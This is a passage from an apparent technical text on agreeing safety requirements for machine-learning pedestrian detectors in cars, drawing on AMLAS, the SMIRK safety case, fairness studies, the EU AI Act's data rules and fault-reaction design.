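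The rule assumes that braking always prevents the harm. When it may not, C_M has to be the harm that braking would avert, which depends on facts as well as values. If an attentive driver would catch nine out of ten of the detector's misses, a miss that is 99 times as bad as a false alarm counts as only 9.9 times as bad, and the pedestrians' threshold rises from 0.01 to about 0.09. Two parties with identical values can therefore want different thresholds because one trusts drivers more. A study of driver attention could settle that dispute but not one over whether the right ratio is 99 or 9, so it would help negotiators to know whether they disagree about facts or values.

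The detector's output must also behave like a probability. About one in twenty of the shapes it reports at 0.05 should be pedestrians. Detectors' confidence values often fail this test until engineers correct them using data.

A pedestrian could object to the formula itself, since it adds up harms to different people. With enough jolts to occupants, the total will outweigh one death, and some people reject that on principle. They could set a maximum miss rate first and use the formula only to choose among thresholds that meet that limit.

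### From hazard to requirement with AMLAS

Teams start from a hazard and work down to the component more often than they start from a cost ratio, which is rare. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, divides this process into six stages. The team first identifies which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet. It then translates them into requirements on the model, and then into requirements on the data, trains the model, tests it on data not used in training, and finally checks it inside the whole system. Each stage produces documents for a safety case.

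*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through an example with stop signs. The hazard is that a car enters a junction because it missed the sign. The team decides how many missed signs are acceptable per 1,000 miles, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent driver, and divides that number by the number of signs a car meets in that distance. If the answer were one miss per 1,000 miles and the car met 200 signs, it could miss 0.5% of them.

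The camera records each sign in many images, so the team next works out the share of images in which the detector must find it. The resulting requirement is to detect a stop sign in its correct place in 95% of images taken within 80 metres, a distance calculated from the car's top speed and its braking in bad conditions. Two further requirements limit false detections to under 1% of images and position errors to 1.2 metres.

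Those numbers are safe only in combination with the rest of the car. At 30 images per second, a false detection rate just under 1% would produce a nonexistent stop sign about every three seconds. The component that decides whether to stop therefore has to ignore isolated detections, and anyone who accepts the 1% rate is relying on it to do so.

The next stage combines all three requirements into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and rises when a detector finds more signs, reports fewer false ones and draws its boxes more accurately. Under a second requirement, the detector must reach the same score across a table of conditions, such as four levels of rain and three levels of damage to the sign.

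A single score is convenient for developers, but it hides the balance between errors that the parties may have argued over. A detector that misses more signs can keep the same score if it places its boxes more accurately. Paterson and colleagues warn that a single value can rarely define safe performance, and they require the team to show that a model with the chosen score still meets the three original requirements. That check is essential because those requirements are the last in the chain that a road safety group could easily discuss.

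### SMIRK's hazards and priorities

The SMIRK safety case applies AMLAS to a complete pedestrian emergency brake. Researchers and companies in Sweden built SMIRK in a two-year project and published its code, data and requirements, so outsiders can follow each choice. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

When a radar finds an object ahead that the car would reach in less than four seconds, the detector examines the camera image. If it detects a pedestrian, another learned component checks whether the image resembles the training data, and simple rules reject implausible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes with full force. The operational design domain is a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and no more than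 one pedestrian.

All the organisations in the project took part in an online workshop to identify hazards, and they found two. A missed pedestrian has very high severity, but they judged it easy to control because the driver can still brake. "Ghost braking", the result of a false alarm, has somewhat lower severity but can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it. The participants concluded that the learned component needed safety requirements against both.

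The argument about control is reasonable for a driver-assistance system, but it requires the safety case to assume that the driver is paying attention. Pedestrians depend on that assumption without being able to check it.

The team also gave ten qualities of the system a high, medium or low priority:

- **High:** functional suitability (the system does what it is for), reliability and fairness.
- **Medium:** performance efficiency, maintainability and interpretability.
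- **Low:** compatibility with other systems, usability, security and portability.

This is an unusually open record of values, and it includes reasons that a reader can disagree with. Security has low priority because the safety standard that the team followed excludes deliberate attacks, and usability has low priority because the driver never operates SMIRK directly. The list is less helpful when two qualities with the same priority conflict, as reliability and fairness do in SMIRK's test results.

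### SMIRK's numbers and where they came from

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* starts from one system safety requirement, that the car brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team split it into one requirement to identify pedestrians and another to reject input that does not resemble the training data. It then wrote six performance requirements:

1. The detector identifies pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy.
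2. It misses no more than 7% within 50 metres.
3. It produces false positives in no more than 0.1% of images within 80 metres.
4. In 99% of sequences of five images, it misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image.
5. It places pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position.
6. It processes at least ten images per second.

None of these figures came from a risk acceptance criterion. The 93% is from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and an earlier study of detectors inspired the limits of 7% and 0.1%. The four-second limit came from an older system, although the team checked it against braking distances. The team also tested the 93% in its own simulations, which showed that the detector can reach that figure but not that the remaining risk is acceptable.

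Several of SMIRK's other figures come from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), which specifies a detector for a self-driving car approaching a crossing and gives reasons for its figures. The detector may miss a pedestrian in one image out of five because computing power is limited and the next component ignores changes that last for a single image. The camera in that paper took 30 images per second, so five images covered a sixth of a second. SMIRK keeps the one-in-five rule but uses ten images per second, so the rule tolerates gaps three times as long. Its five images cover half a second, in which a car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 metres.

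Publishing the reasons for a requirement also lets readers catch mistakes that they could not detect from the number alone. Gauerhof and colleagues require detection at 50 metres, reasoning that a car travelling at 60 km/h and slowing by 20 km/h every second needs about that distance to stop. But such a car stops in three seconds and covers only about 25 metres. Either the requirement includes a large unstated margin or the arithmetic is wrong.

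Four robustness requirements specify that SMIRK must work everywhere in its operational design domain and identify upright pedestrians whatever their pose, size or appearance. None of the four has its own numerical target.

The SMIRK team drew up data requirements under four headings that AMLAS also uses. The data must be *relevant* (every image shows a road from a vehicle), *complete* (pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres), *balanced* (fair with respect to gender and age) and *accurate* (a labelled box is at most 10% larger than it needs to be). Gauerhof and colleagues had asked for a "sufficient range" of pedestrians and distances. The team deliberately removed the word "sufficient" and asked for all types of pedestrian in the domain.

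"All types" meant the eight human figures in the simulator's catalogue, where all the children are boys and all the road workers are men. The team compared the resulting mix with Swedish accident statistics. They chose to make it resemble fatal accidents, with a larger share of women, which was also a choice about whose risk the data should reflect.

### What the out-of-distribution check cost

A learned detector can give a wrong result with high confidence when an object is unlike anything in its training data. SMIRK's out-of-distribution check is meant to catch such objects using an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder learns from the training images, so it rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the rebuilt image differs from the original by more than a threshold, SMIRK treats the object as an anomaly and does not brake.

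SMIRK needed this check because of the limit on false positives. The team had chosen the detector's confidence threshold, 0.448, to meet that limit on its development data. If 0.448 is treated as a probability in the formula above, it would mean that a missed pedestrian is only 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. The team did not claim this, and the confidence value may not be a true probability. But a team can set a threshold to meet a limit on one kind of error without weighing the two kinds against each other.

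The detector still exceeded the limit on new images. The results below come from a test that engineers outside the development team ran on the verification data.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
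| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Within 80 metres, the check reduced false positives from 330 to 23 but raised misses from 210 to 2,972, so the team accepted nine more missed images for every false positive it removed. Many of the 330 false positives were not dangerous, because they were real children for whom braking would have been right. The test counted them as false because the detector's box overlapped too little with the true one.

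A detector that misses a pedestrian in one image can still detect them later, because it usually gets another chance in the next image. SMIRK's anomaly check makes this less reliable because it follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". If it wrongly rejects a person, that person stays rejected however clear the later images are.

Most of the new misses were of a road worker, the only man in the verification data. Misses in the group labelled "male pedestrians" rose from 54 to 2,600, while misses of women rose from 74 to 87. The training data contained no road workers, so his clothes may have been too unusual for the autoencoder. With the check switched on, SMIRK missed him in 3.8% of images and the woman in 0.13%.

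The overall limit of 7% is still met, so the requirement is recorded as met in the safety case. The safety case lists children and partly hidden pedestrians as weak points, but not the road worker. Fairness had a high priority, and the specification required detection regardless of a person's appearance, but it set no maximum acceptable difference between groups, so the system could not fail a test of fairness.

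With the check, false positives were at about a seventh of their limit, so the team could have made the check more lenient and rejected fewer people. Instead, the team set it to reject roughly as many images as there were true outliers in its validation data, a rule that does not depend on how harmful a miss would be.

The last row of the table shows a more basic problem. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the team tested against a limit of 3% and did not explain the difference. The complete system's rate is 2.3%, so it passes the test but violates the requirement. The discrepancy may be an editing error, but a party that had agreed to the 1% limit would have been entitled to know about it.

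In the simulated drives, SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and never for the cones, cubes and other shapes. Two scenarios still ended in collisions because the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. The drives are limited evidence of how SMIRK would perform on real roads, because the simulated scenes hardly vary and every pedestrian has the same radar signature.

### Who inspected the requirements

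The project checked its system requirements and data requirements in two separate Fagan inspections, a formal review method. Each reviewer read the document alone from an assigned perspective, and the reviewers met two weeks later to compare findings. The lead authors then revised the text, and whoever had raised a problem confirmed that the revision solved it.

The first inspection led to two requirements, one to detect pedestrians of any size and one to detect them whatever their appearance, so the reviewers' consensus deserves some weight.

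But every reviewer worked in automotive research and development, for one of the organisations that wrote the safety case. They could judge whether a requirement was clear and testable, but they had no special standing to accept a 7% miss rate on behalf of people who walk along country roads, and the project did not consult any of those pedestrians. This harms no one in a simulator, but a manufacturer that used the same process for a real car would have a consensus only among engineers.

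Even where the engineers agreed, nobody can look up which company accepted which number. The industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, and the project, for good legal reasons, largely removed the record of who had contributed what.

The team members also spent considerable time agreeing on how to count errors, and newcomers found it baffling that a detected pedestrian could be a "false positive". An outside group would need at least as much explanation before it could meaningfully accept a 0.1% limit.

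### What gets lost between levels

SMIRK borrowed its thresholds, but a team can also calculate them from an accepted level of risk. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) tries to do this for a system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. It starts with a requirement that the car leaves its safe area less than once in 100 million hours of driving. From this it derives that the car's estimated position may be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for at most 143 images in a row.

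The next step is to calculate how often the lane detector may be wrong in a single image. Errors tend to persist from one image to the next, so the calculation increases the failure probability by 5% with each image. The resulting maximum error rate is 2.7%, or an accuracy of at least 0.973. The final accuracy requirement is lower, at 0.889. Shahbeigi and colleagues explain that they balanced the calculated value against test results and safeguards elsewhere in the car.

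That change lets the detector be wrong about four times as often, so it is a decision about how much risk to take. It may be justified, because a good safeguard can make up for a weaker detector. But the paper does not show how much each safeguard contributes, so a regulator who accepted the figure of 100 million hours cannot check whether 0.889 is still enough to meet it.

In the same example, the meaning of the 0.66-metre limit also changed. It began as a limit on the *maximum* error in the car's position, but for the model it became a limit on the *average* squared error, still written as 0.66 metres. A model can meet a limit on the average and still make a few very large errors. Squaring also changes the scale, because a mean squared error of 0.66 square metres corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 metres, which is more than the original maximum.

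The case study also offers a partial remedy in the form of a fixed template for requirements on learned components. The writer has to fill in the context, the measure, the limit, the number of images, the probability of failure and the confidence in the claim. The parties can see from any blank field what they have not yet agreed. In SMIRK's requirement on appearance, for example, the measure and the limit would have been blank. The template also ties each requirement to a defined set of conditions, such as sun or rain, so a good result in sun cannot be used in place of a missing result in rain.

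Some of the meaning lost in turning acceptable risk into measurable requirements was never precise. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025), a survey of the research, discusses the view that nobody can fully specify the concept "pedestrian". People who label data use their own idea of it, and those ideas change over time. In one experiment the survey cites, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and their two sets of labels agreed only 81% of the time. Labelling pedestrians may be easier than labelling web pages, but any inconsistency in the labels still makes the measured miss rate less exact.

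Recall, the share of real pedestrians that a detector finds, also leaves out context. It counts a missed person on the pavement the same as a missed person in front of the car, though only the second miss is likely to be fatal. The survey therefore warns that high recall does not by itself show that a system is safe.

Assumptions about behaviour can be lost in the same way. Gauerhof and colleagues assume, to keep their example simple, that pedestrians cross only at the crossing. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed her bicycle across a road away from any crossing. American investigators found that the software's design did not account for pedestrians who cross in such places. A requirement that covers only pedestrians at crossings can be complete, measurable and fully met without covering someone who is killed while crossing elsewhere.

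A traceability matrix is the usual tool for connecting levels of requirements. It is a table with a cross wherever one requirement supports another. SMIRK's matrix links its ML requirements to its data requirements and shows, for example, that the requirement to include all types of pedestrian supports the requirement on appearance. A cross shows that a link exists but not whether it is strong enough. The detector could satisfy both of these requirements and still miss the road worker thirty times as often.

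Shahbeigi and Hawkins consider satisfaction arguments more promising. These are short written explanations of why meeting the lower-level requirements is enough to meet the higher-level one. For SMIRK, this would have meant explaining why a 7% miss rate, however the misses are spread among people, is compatible with braking whenever a collision is imminent. The survey found few practical methods for making such arguments about learned components, and little sign that industry has adopted the ones that exist.

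## Agreeing what the data must contain

Agreeing on a limit such as "at most 7% missed" settles little unless the parties also agree on which images the test will use. The same detector can meet the limit on sunny streets and exceed it in the rain.

### Test data as the specification

Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, three engineers at DENSO, a Japanese car-parts supplier, proposed making the images part of the agreement. In *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance* (2018), they argued that training data should improve the model, while test data should accurately reflect the conditions in which people will use it. A year later, in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, they treated the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. Under this approach, the developer specifies the test data at the start of the project and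 the client has to agree to them.

Developers more often collect one set of images and split it at random. The two parts are then similar, but nobody knows how closely either matches the streets. If it never rained during filming, the test set contains no rain either, and the detector still gets a good score. Under the DENSO proposal, the parties first write down the conditions they expect and how common each one is, and the developer then collects images to match. The supplier can still choose its training images, as it would any other design detail.

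Banks and Ashmore (2019), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, take the rival view that the training data hold the detailed requirements. *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning* lists nine things that people therefore need to be confident of, including that the training data are sufficient, unbiased and consistent with each other. In its fictional example, a drone uses four sensors to determine whether it has landed. The training data should include landings in which one sensor fails, but Banks and Ashmore think it unreasonable to expect landings in which three fail at once.

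Test data are a better specification than training data for parties who need to check whether they got what they agreed to, because nobody can tell from the training images how a detector will behave. A supplier could fill 40% of its training set with rainy images and still deliver a detector that misses people in the rain. The training data are still worth inspecting for gaps, since they determine what the detector learns and a gap can cause failures that the test never reveals. The DENSO engineers presented their process as a hypothesis and did not report trying it on a real contract.

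### A table of conditions

The DENSO papers illustrate the idea with a table that gives each condition's share of the test data:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 40% | 30% |
| Rainy | 20% | 10% |

Each of the four conditions can have its own performance target. In the example, a model that tells pedestrians from vehicles must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles on a fine day, and 85% of each on a rainy night. Kuwajima and colleagues explain that there are many pedestrians on fine days and many vehicles on rainy nights, so each group gets priority when it is numerous.

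These targets already reflect a value judgement. The model is allowed to mistake a pedestrian for a vehicle 15% of the time on a rainy night but only 10% of the time on a fine day, because fewer people walk in the rain. That makes sense to someone who wants to keep the total number of errors down, but less sense to a person walking home in the rain, who is also harder for the driver to see. The example has no target for failing to detect a pedestrian, which is the most important error for a braking car, so the parties would have to add one.

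The shares matter as much as the targets. Suppose a detector finds 95% of pedestrians in three of the conditions and 50% on rainy nights. Weighted by the shares in the table, its overall score is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%. If the four conditions count equally, the score is (3 × 95% + 50%) / 4 = 83.75%. Now suppose that 40% of pedestrian deaths in the region happen on rainy nights, and the parties weight the conditions by deaths:

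| How the parties combine the results | Score |
|---|---|
| By the shares in the table | 90.5% |
| All four conditions equally | 83.75% |
| By share of pedestrian deaths | 77% |
| Worst condition only | 50% |

If the contract requires 90%, the detector passes on the first line and fails on the other three, though all four scores are correct. The first score measures how well the detector works over a typical year of driving, which is roughly what a car owner experiences. The third measures how well it works where people die. Whoever sets the shares therefore decides whose risk the score reflects.

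The shares also affect where the supplier spends its money. With the shares in the table, one extra percentage point of detection on fine days raises the overall score by 0.4 points, compared with 0.1 for rainy nights. A supplier slightly short of its target will therefore work on fine days first.

Setting a minimum for each condition, such as 90% in all four, prevents good results in sunshine from making up for bad ones on rainy nights. It will usually cost more, and the parties still have to decide which conditions get their own minimum, since a single row for rainy nights can combine well-lit city streets with unlit country roads.

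The parties also need to specify what the shares count, such as images or pedestrians. Rainy nights might account for 10% of the images but only 3% of the pedestrians, because most people stay indoors. If they count pedestrians, the same detector scores 93.65%.

The method of selecting images can shift a score in unexpected directions. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) compares random frames from a driving dataset with frames selected because they looked risky. The same detector found 4.5% of the pedestrians in the random frames and 12.7% in the risky ones. The risky frames contained more pedestrians, and the detector reported at least one person in more of them. We can't infer much about commercial products from a detector that misses 87% of people, but the result is a good reason to agree on the selection method before anyone has seen a score.

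### Which people the data must cover

A table of weather and light can still hide a group of people. The largest recent measurement by age and skin tone comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*. They ran eight published pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. Two annotators labelled the people in the images by age group and gender, and the researchers took skin-tone labels from an American dataset that already had them. They then compared how often the detectors missed each group, on average:

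| Group | Missed overall | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.75% | 37.72% |
| Children | 43.89% | 63.20% |
| Men | 20.32% | 33.20% |
| Women | 21.52% | 36.57% |
| Lighter skin | 30.15% | 47.17% |
| Darker skin | 29.71% | 44.01% |

All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up less of the image. That may well be the cause, but it doesn't reduce the risk to a child. The detectors were publicly available research models, so the percentages are weak evidence about any particular car on sale.

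The evidence on skin tone is much weaker. The average difference was under half a percentage point, although three detectors missed people with lighter skin significantly more often, by 2 to 4 points. By contrast, an earlier study cited in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) found 2.8% lower precision for people with darker skin in poor light. Li and colleagues could count only 789 people with darker skin, all from the American dataset, because the European datasets contained too few to be worth labelling. A European manufacturer that tested only on European images could not have detected a problem for this group.

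The parties also have to choose between limiting the gap between groups and limiting the miss rate of the worst-off group. One of the eight detectors, Faster R-CNN, missed 5% of adults and 26% of children, a gap of 21 points. Another, PRNet, missed 45% of adults and 61% of children, a gap of 16 points. A rule that limits only the gap would favour PRNet, which missed more than twice as many children as Faster R-CNN. A maximum miss rate for children protects them better, and the parties can still use the gap as a warning sign.

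A limit for children also requires enough children in the test data. Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels, or 3%, were children. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which presents a detector for young pedestrians, also reports that the usual datasets lack age labels and often fail to represent the young. If a detector misses none of *n* children, the parties can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a limit of one in a thousand, it would have to detect 3,000 different children without a miss. If 3% of pedestrians are children, finding that many would take a random sample of about 100,000 pedestrians. Filming near schools and giving children a separate row in the table would be cheaper, as long as nobody treats the test set as a sample of ordinary driving.

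Technical rules can unintentionally exclude children from a test. Like many researchers, Li and colleagues labelled only images containing pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely hidden. A person's height in an image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance from the camera. If a 1.75-metre adult falls below the cut-off at 70 metres, a 1-metre child falls below it at 40, so the test leaves out children between those distances while still including adults. *Descriptor* (2026), which introduces a dataset from thermal cameras, calculates that a child about a metre tall would be only 12 to 23 pixels tall at 50 metres, depending on the camera. Ordinary cameras usually record more detail, but the parties should still state the cut-off as a distance so they can compare it with the car's braking distance.

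Stakeholders would not think of some of the groups at risk. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians filmed in 31 European cities and compared the results by posture. The detectors were more likely to miss people who had their legs together, held their arms straight or stood side-on to the camera. Hidden legs also lowered detection more than a hidden head or upper body. Missing people who are side-on is a serious weakness because they are typically crossing the road, but no association represents them as a group. The list of groups therefore has to draw on measured errors as well as stakeholders' suggestions.

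### What counts as a pedestrian

Some figures in street images are hard to classify. *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024) collects examples in which low visibility or an obstacle hides most of a person. People with bicycles can be hard to classify even in clear images. A person with both feet on the pedals is a rider, and a person pushing the bicycle is a pedestrian, but sometimes the picture doesn't show whether a foot is on the ground. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle when the Uber test car killed her, so the definition needs to make clear which class such people belong to. The safest definition for a car that has to brake for both would put riders and pedestrians in one class.

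A written definition will not remove all disagreement between annotators, so the parties must also decide how to resolve the rest. Suppose three annotators look at 1,000 figures that might be people. All three mark 900 as pedestrians, two mark another 60, and only one marks the last 40. The detector reports 880 of the first group, 30 of the second and 8 of the third.

| A figure counts as a pedestrian if | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate |
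|---|---|---|---|
| all three annotators mark it | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| at least two mark it | 960 | 50 | 5.2% |
| at least one marks it | 1,000 | 82 | 8.2% |

With a limit of 7%, the detector passes under the first two rules and fails under the third. A supplier has reason to prefer the first rule, and can argue that some of the figures only one annotator marked are signposts. A pedestrians' association can reply that people in fog or behind parked cars are the ones annotators disagree about. The parties could report results for the doubtful figures separately, which would show how the detector handles them without anyone having to decide what they are.

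Li and colleagues had an arbitrator discuss each disagreement with the two annotators until they reached a consensus. The annotators agreed closely on age even before any discussion, scoring between 0.83 and 0.93 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, they judged only people who were fairly large and clear in the image. In 1,856 of 5,933 images, nearly a third, neither the annotators nor the arbitrator could tell whether it was raining. Those images don't fit in a table with rows only for "fine" and "rainy", so the parties should define rain by something that the car or a weather station can record.

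Agreement falls further when annotators have to judge how bad something is. *Passable for Whom?* (2026) compares 25,157 pairs of severity ratings for barriers on pavements, such as missing kerb ramps. Two people who rated the same barrier agreed only weakly, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.44 depending on the type of barrier. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, but a high kerb also matters more to someone in a wheelchair than to someone on foot. Averaging the ratings would treat that difference as noise. Parties who want data on severity therefore have to agree on who the annotators should be as well as what they should do.

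### What European law requires of the data

Article 10 of the EU AI Act turns some of these choices into legal duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Training data, test data and the validation data used for tuning must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Their statistical properties must suit the people in relation to whom the system will be used, a group that can include people who never operate it. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must also manage the data's origin and labelling, and the assumptions about what the data represent. It must check for gaps in the data and for biases that could affect health and safety.

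These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists individually, such as software for selecting job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval.

Even then, Article 10 will not apply directly to the braking car, because cars belong to a group of products to which only a few of the Act's other articles apply. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The 2026 regulation moved machinery, which could include some care robots, into the same group and required the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028. A heart monitor that needs outside certification as a medical device remains fully subject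 to the Act, unless the Commission decides that medical law already protects patients equally well.

For the heart monitor, "sufficiently representative" leaves open at least what the data should represent and how many patients it should include. Suppose people over 80 make up 5% of the monitor's buyers but suffer a third of the dangerous heart rhythms. Their share of the test data could match either figure. SMIRK's developers faced the same choice when they matched the pedestrians in their data to fatal accidents. Data can be "free of errors" only if each recording has one correct label, but two cardiologists may read the same recording differently. Until a standard or a court settles these terms, each provider has to interpret them, and would be wise to get patients and doctors to accept its interpretation before collecting any data.

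Privacy law limits what the parties can collect. A monitor's maker may need data on ethnic origin or health to check whether the monitor works equally well for everyone. European law protects these data especially strictly, unlike data on age and gender. Under the Act's new Article 4a, providers may use specially protected data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including artificial data, would not suffice. They must not give other parties access to the data, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias or the storage period ends.

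These conditions make it hard to use test data as a shared specification. A client that is not allowed to see the sensitive records cannot fully check them, and the provider may have to delete them before it tests the next version. The parties can still agree on how many people each group must contain and how to run the test, and share only the results.

The first difficulty for the braking car is filming, because passers-by have not agreed to appear in a dataset. Parents may want the detector tested on many more children but object to a camera car outside the school. Hired actors or simulated children would avoid that problem, but a catalogue of simulated figures can have little variety, as with SMIRK's, which has only eight.

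### Revising the data requirement

One objection is that nobody can specify the data in advance. The DENSO paper *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* acknowledges that even the word "pedestrian" is hard to define fully. Combinations of conditions add to the difficulty. Ten conditions with three possible values each, such as no rain, light rain and heavy rain, produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations.

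A partial answer is to require only that every pair of values occurs somewhere in the data. Ten conditions with three values each form 45 pairs of conditions, and each pair has nine combinations of values. The test set therefore has to cover 405 combinations, and one image can cover 45 of them. But this requirement can miss a danger that arises only when three conditions coincide, such as a child in dark clothes at night. Software that searches for missing combinations also proposes odd ones. Sahu and Carlan mention sunshine with snow and a rainbow in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (2024), and note that someone has to filter the suggestions by how likely they are in real life.

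The parties can revise the data requirement as data arrive. Sahu and Carlan describe a four-step method for this. The team first chooses a measure of some weakness in the data, such as missing combinations of conditions. If the data fall short on that measure, the team collects new images. It then checks whether the model does worse on the new images, which would mean they have exposed a weakness. Finally, it can repeat the process with a different measure. In trials with a stop-sign recogniser and a system that finds railway tracks, measured performance fell on the extended test sets, as intended. This is good evidence that the method finds weaknesses, but not that it finds all of them. Sahu and Carlan acknowledge that many situations will remain untested and want runtime monitors to catch those.

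If the parties can revise their agreement, one of them can also weaken it. A supplier that may replace test images after seeing the results can drop the difficult ones. If its payment depends on the score, it loses money whenever it adds a hard case, even though the purpose of the method is to add such cases. The parties could keep a fixed set of images for comparing versions and a growing set for finding new problems, and require everyone's consent to remove an image or lower a target.

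They also need to decide who takes part in revisions. PEGASUS, a German project that the DENSO engineers recommend as a model, continuously collected driving scenarios from test drives and the market. Its members were vehicle manufacturers, suppliers, tool vendors, certification organisations and research institutes, with no group representing pedestrians.

Data also go out of date. In the earlier example, if rainy nights grow from 10% to 20% of driving, the detector's overall score falls from 90.5% to 86%, even though the detector has not changed. Minimums for each condition would still be valid after this shift, but not after a change within a condition, such as the arrival of electric scooters. The DENSO engineers suggest comparing the test data with what cars encounter in use, and then either updating the model or at least detecting the difference. The agreement should therefore state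 how large a difference triggers new tests and who pays for them, because a supplier that has already delivered its detector has little reason to look for a difference.

When important data are missing, the parties can restrict where the system operates. Banks and Ashmore suggest this for their drone, which might have to avoid some conditions until someone has collected landing data in them. The makers of the braking car could leave rainy nights out of its operational design domain until they have enough images. This is more honest than reporting an average that hides the gap, and drivers can read about the restriction in the manual. However, pedestrians on rainy nights will have no way of knowing which cars can brake for them.

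## Agreeing how the system reacts when something fails

Even carefully chosen test data will miss some conditions, and cameras and computers break in ordinary use. A specification therefore needs fault-reaction requirements, which state what the system must do when it can no longer work as intended. Parties who have agreed on a miss rate can still disagree about these requirements, because a reaction that protects one group often endangers another.

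### What a fault-reaction requirement contains

A complete fault-reaction requirement has six fields. The table fills them in, with illustrative figures, for a braking car whose camera stops sending images.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | No new image arrives for 0.3 seconds |
| Time allowed | The reaction starts within another 0.2 seconds |
| Reaction | Automatic braking switches off |
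| State to be reached | The driver controls the car without assistance |
| Who must know | The driver, through a sound and a warning light, and the workshop, through the fault log |
| Return to normal | Automatic braking comes back after the car restarts and the camera passes a self-test |

At 50 km/h, the car travels about 7 metres in the half second that these limits allow. A shorter trigger would reduce that distance, but a single lost image might then switch off the brake. The parties can also disagree about the last field. Pedestrians may want the brake back on as soon as the images return, because it can't protect them while it is off. An occupant may prefer to wait for a mechanic, because a damaged camera could cause false alarms.

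After a failure, a system is in a *safe state* if the remaining risk is acceptable. For an emergency brake, this can be "off", provided the driver is paying attention. A care robot lifting a patient out of bed cannot switch off immediately, because it might drop or trap the patient. It might instead reach a safe state by lowering the patient slowly and then stopping.

A driverless car has no driver to hand over to. Its equivalent of a safe state is the *minimal risk condition*, the stable state it must reach when it cannot continue its trip. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite its name, this condition need not carry the lowest possible risk. SAE J3016, the engineering document that defines the term, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A car standing just past a blind bend is stable and stopped, but another car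 could easily hit it.

In *degraded operation*, the system keeps working under tighter limits, such as a lower speed. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, distinguished five degraded states. Cruise (2024) republished them in a filing about the 2023 accident described below.

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless malfunction | Works until the end of its shift |
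| 2 | A tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Finishes the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns to the depot |
| 3 | A malfunction that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over to a safe place and parks with its hazard lights on |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main self-driving functions | Slows gradually while steering out of high-risk areas such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main self-driving functions | Stops quickly in its lane |

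Field staff collect the car in the last three states. The list specifies what the car does and who collects it, but the states are ordered by how well the car can still drive. A car in state 5 stops in its lane because it can do nothing else, which may be bad for everyone nearby.

### When the component is wrong and nothing is broken

A simple program can often detect a hardware fault. A dead camera sends no images, and a faulty wheel sensor disagrees with the other three. But a learned detector that overlooks a pedestrian still delivers its results on time and in the right format, sometimes with high confidence. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, meaning that the component works as built but not well enough for the situation.

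The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists several causes of mistakes besides gaps and wrong labels in the training data. Learning methods tend to make more mistakes in rare situations than in common ones, and a model may rely on a coincidence in the data. One system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

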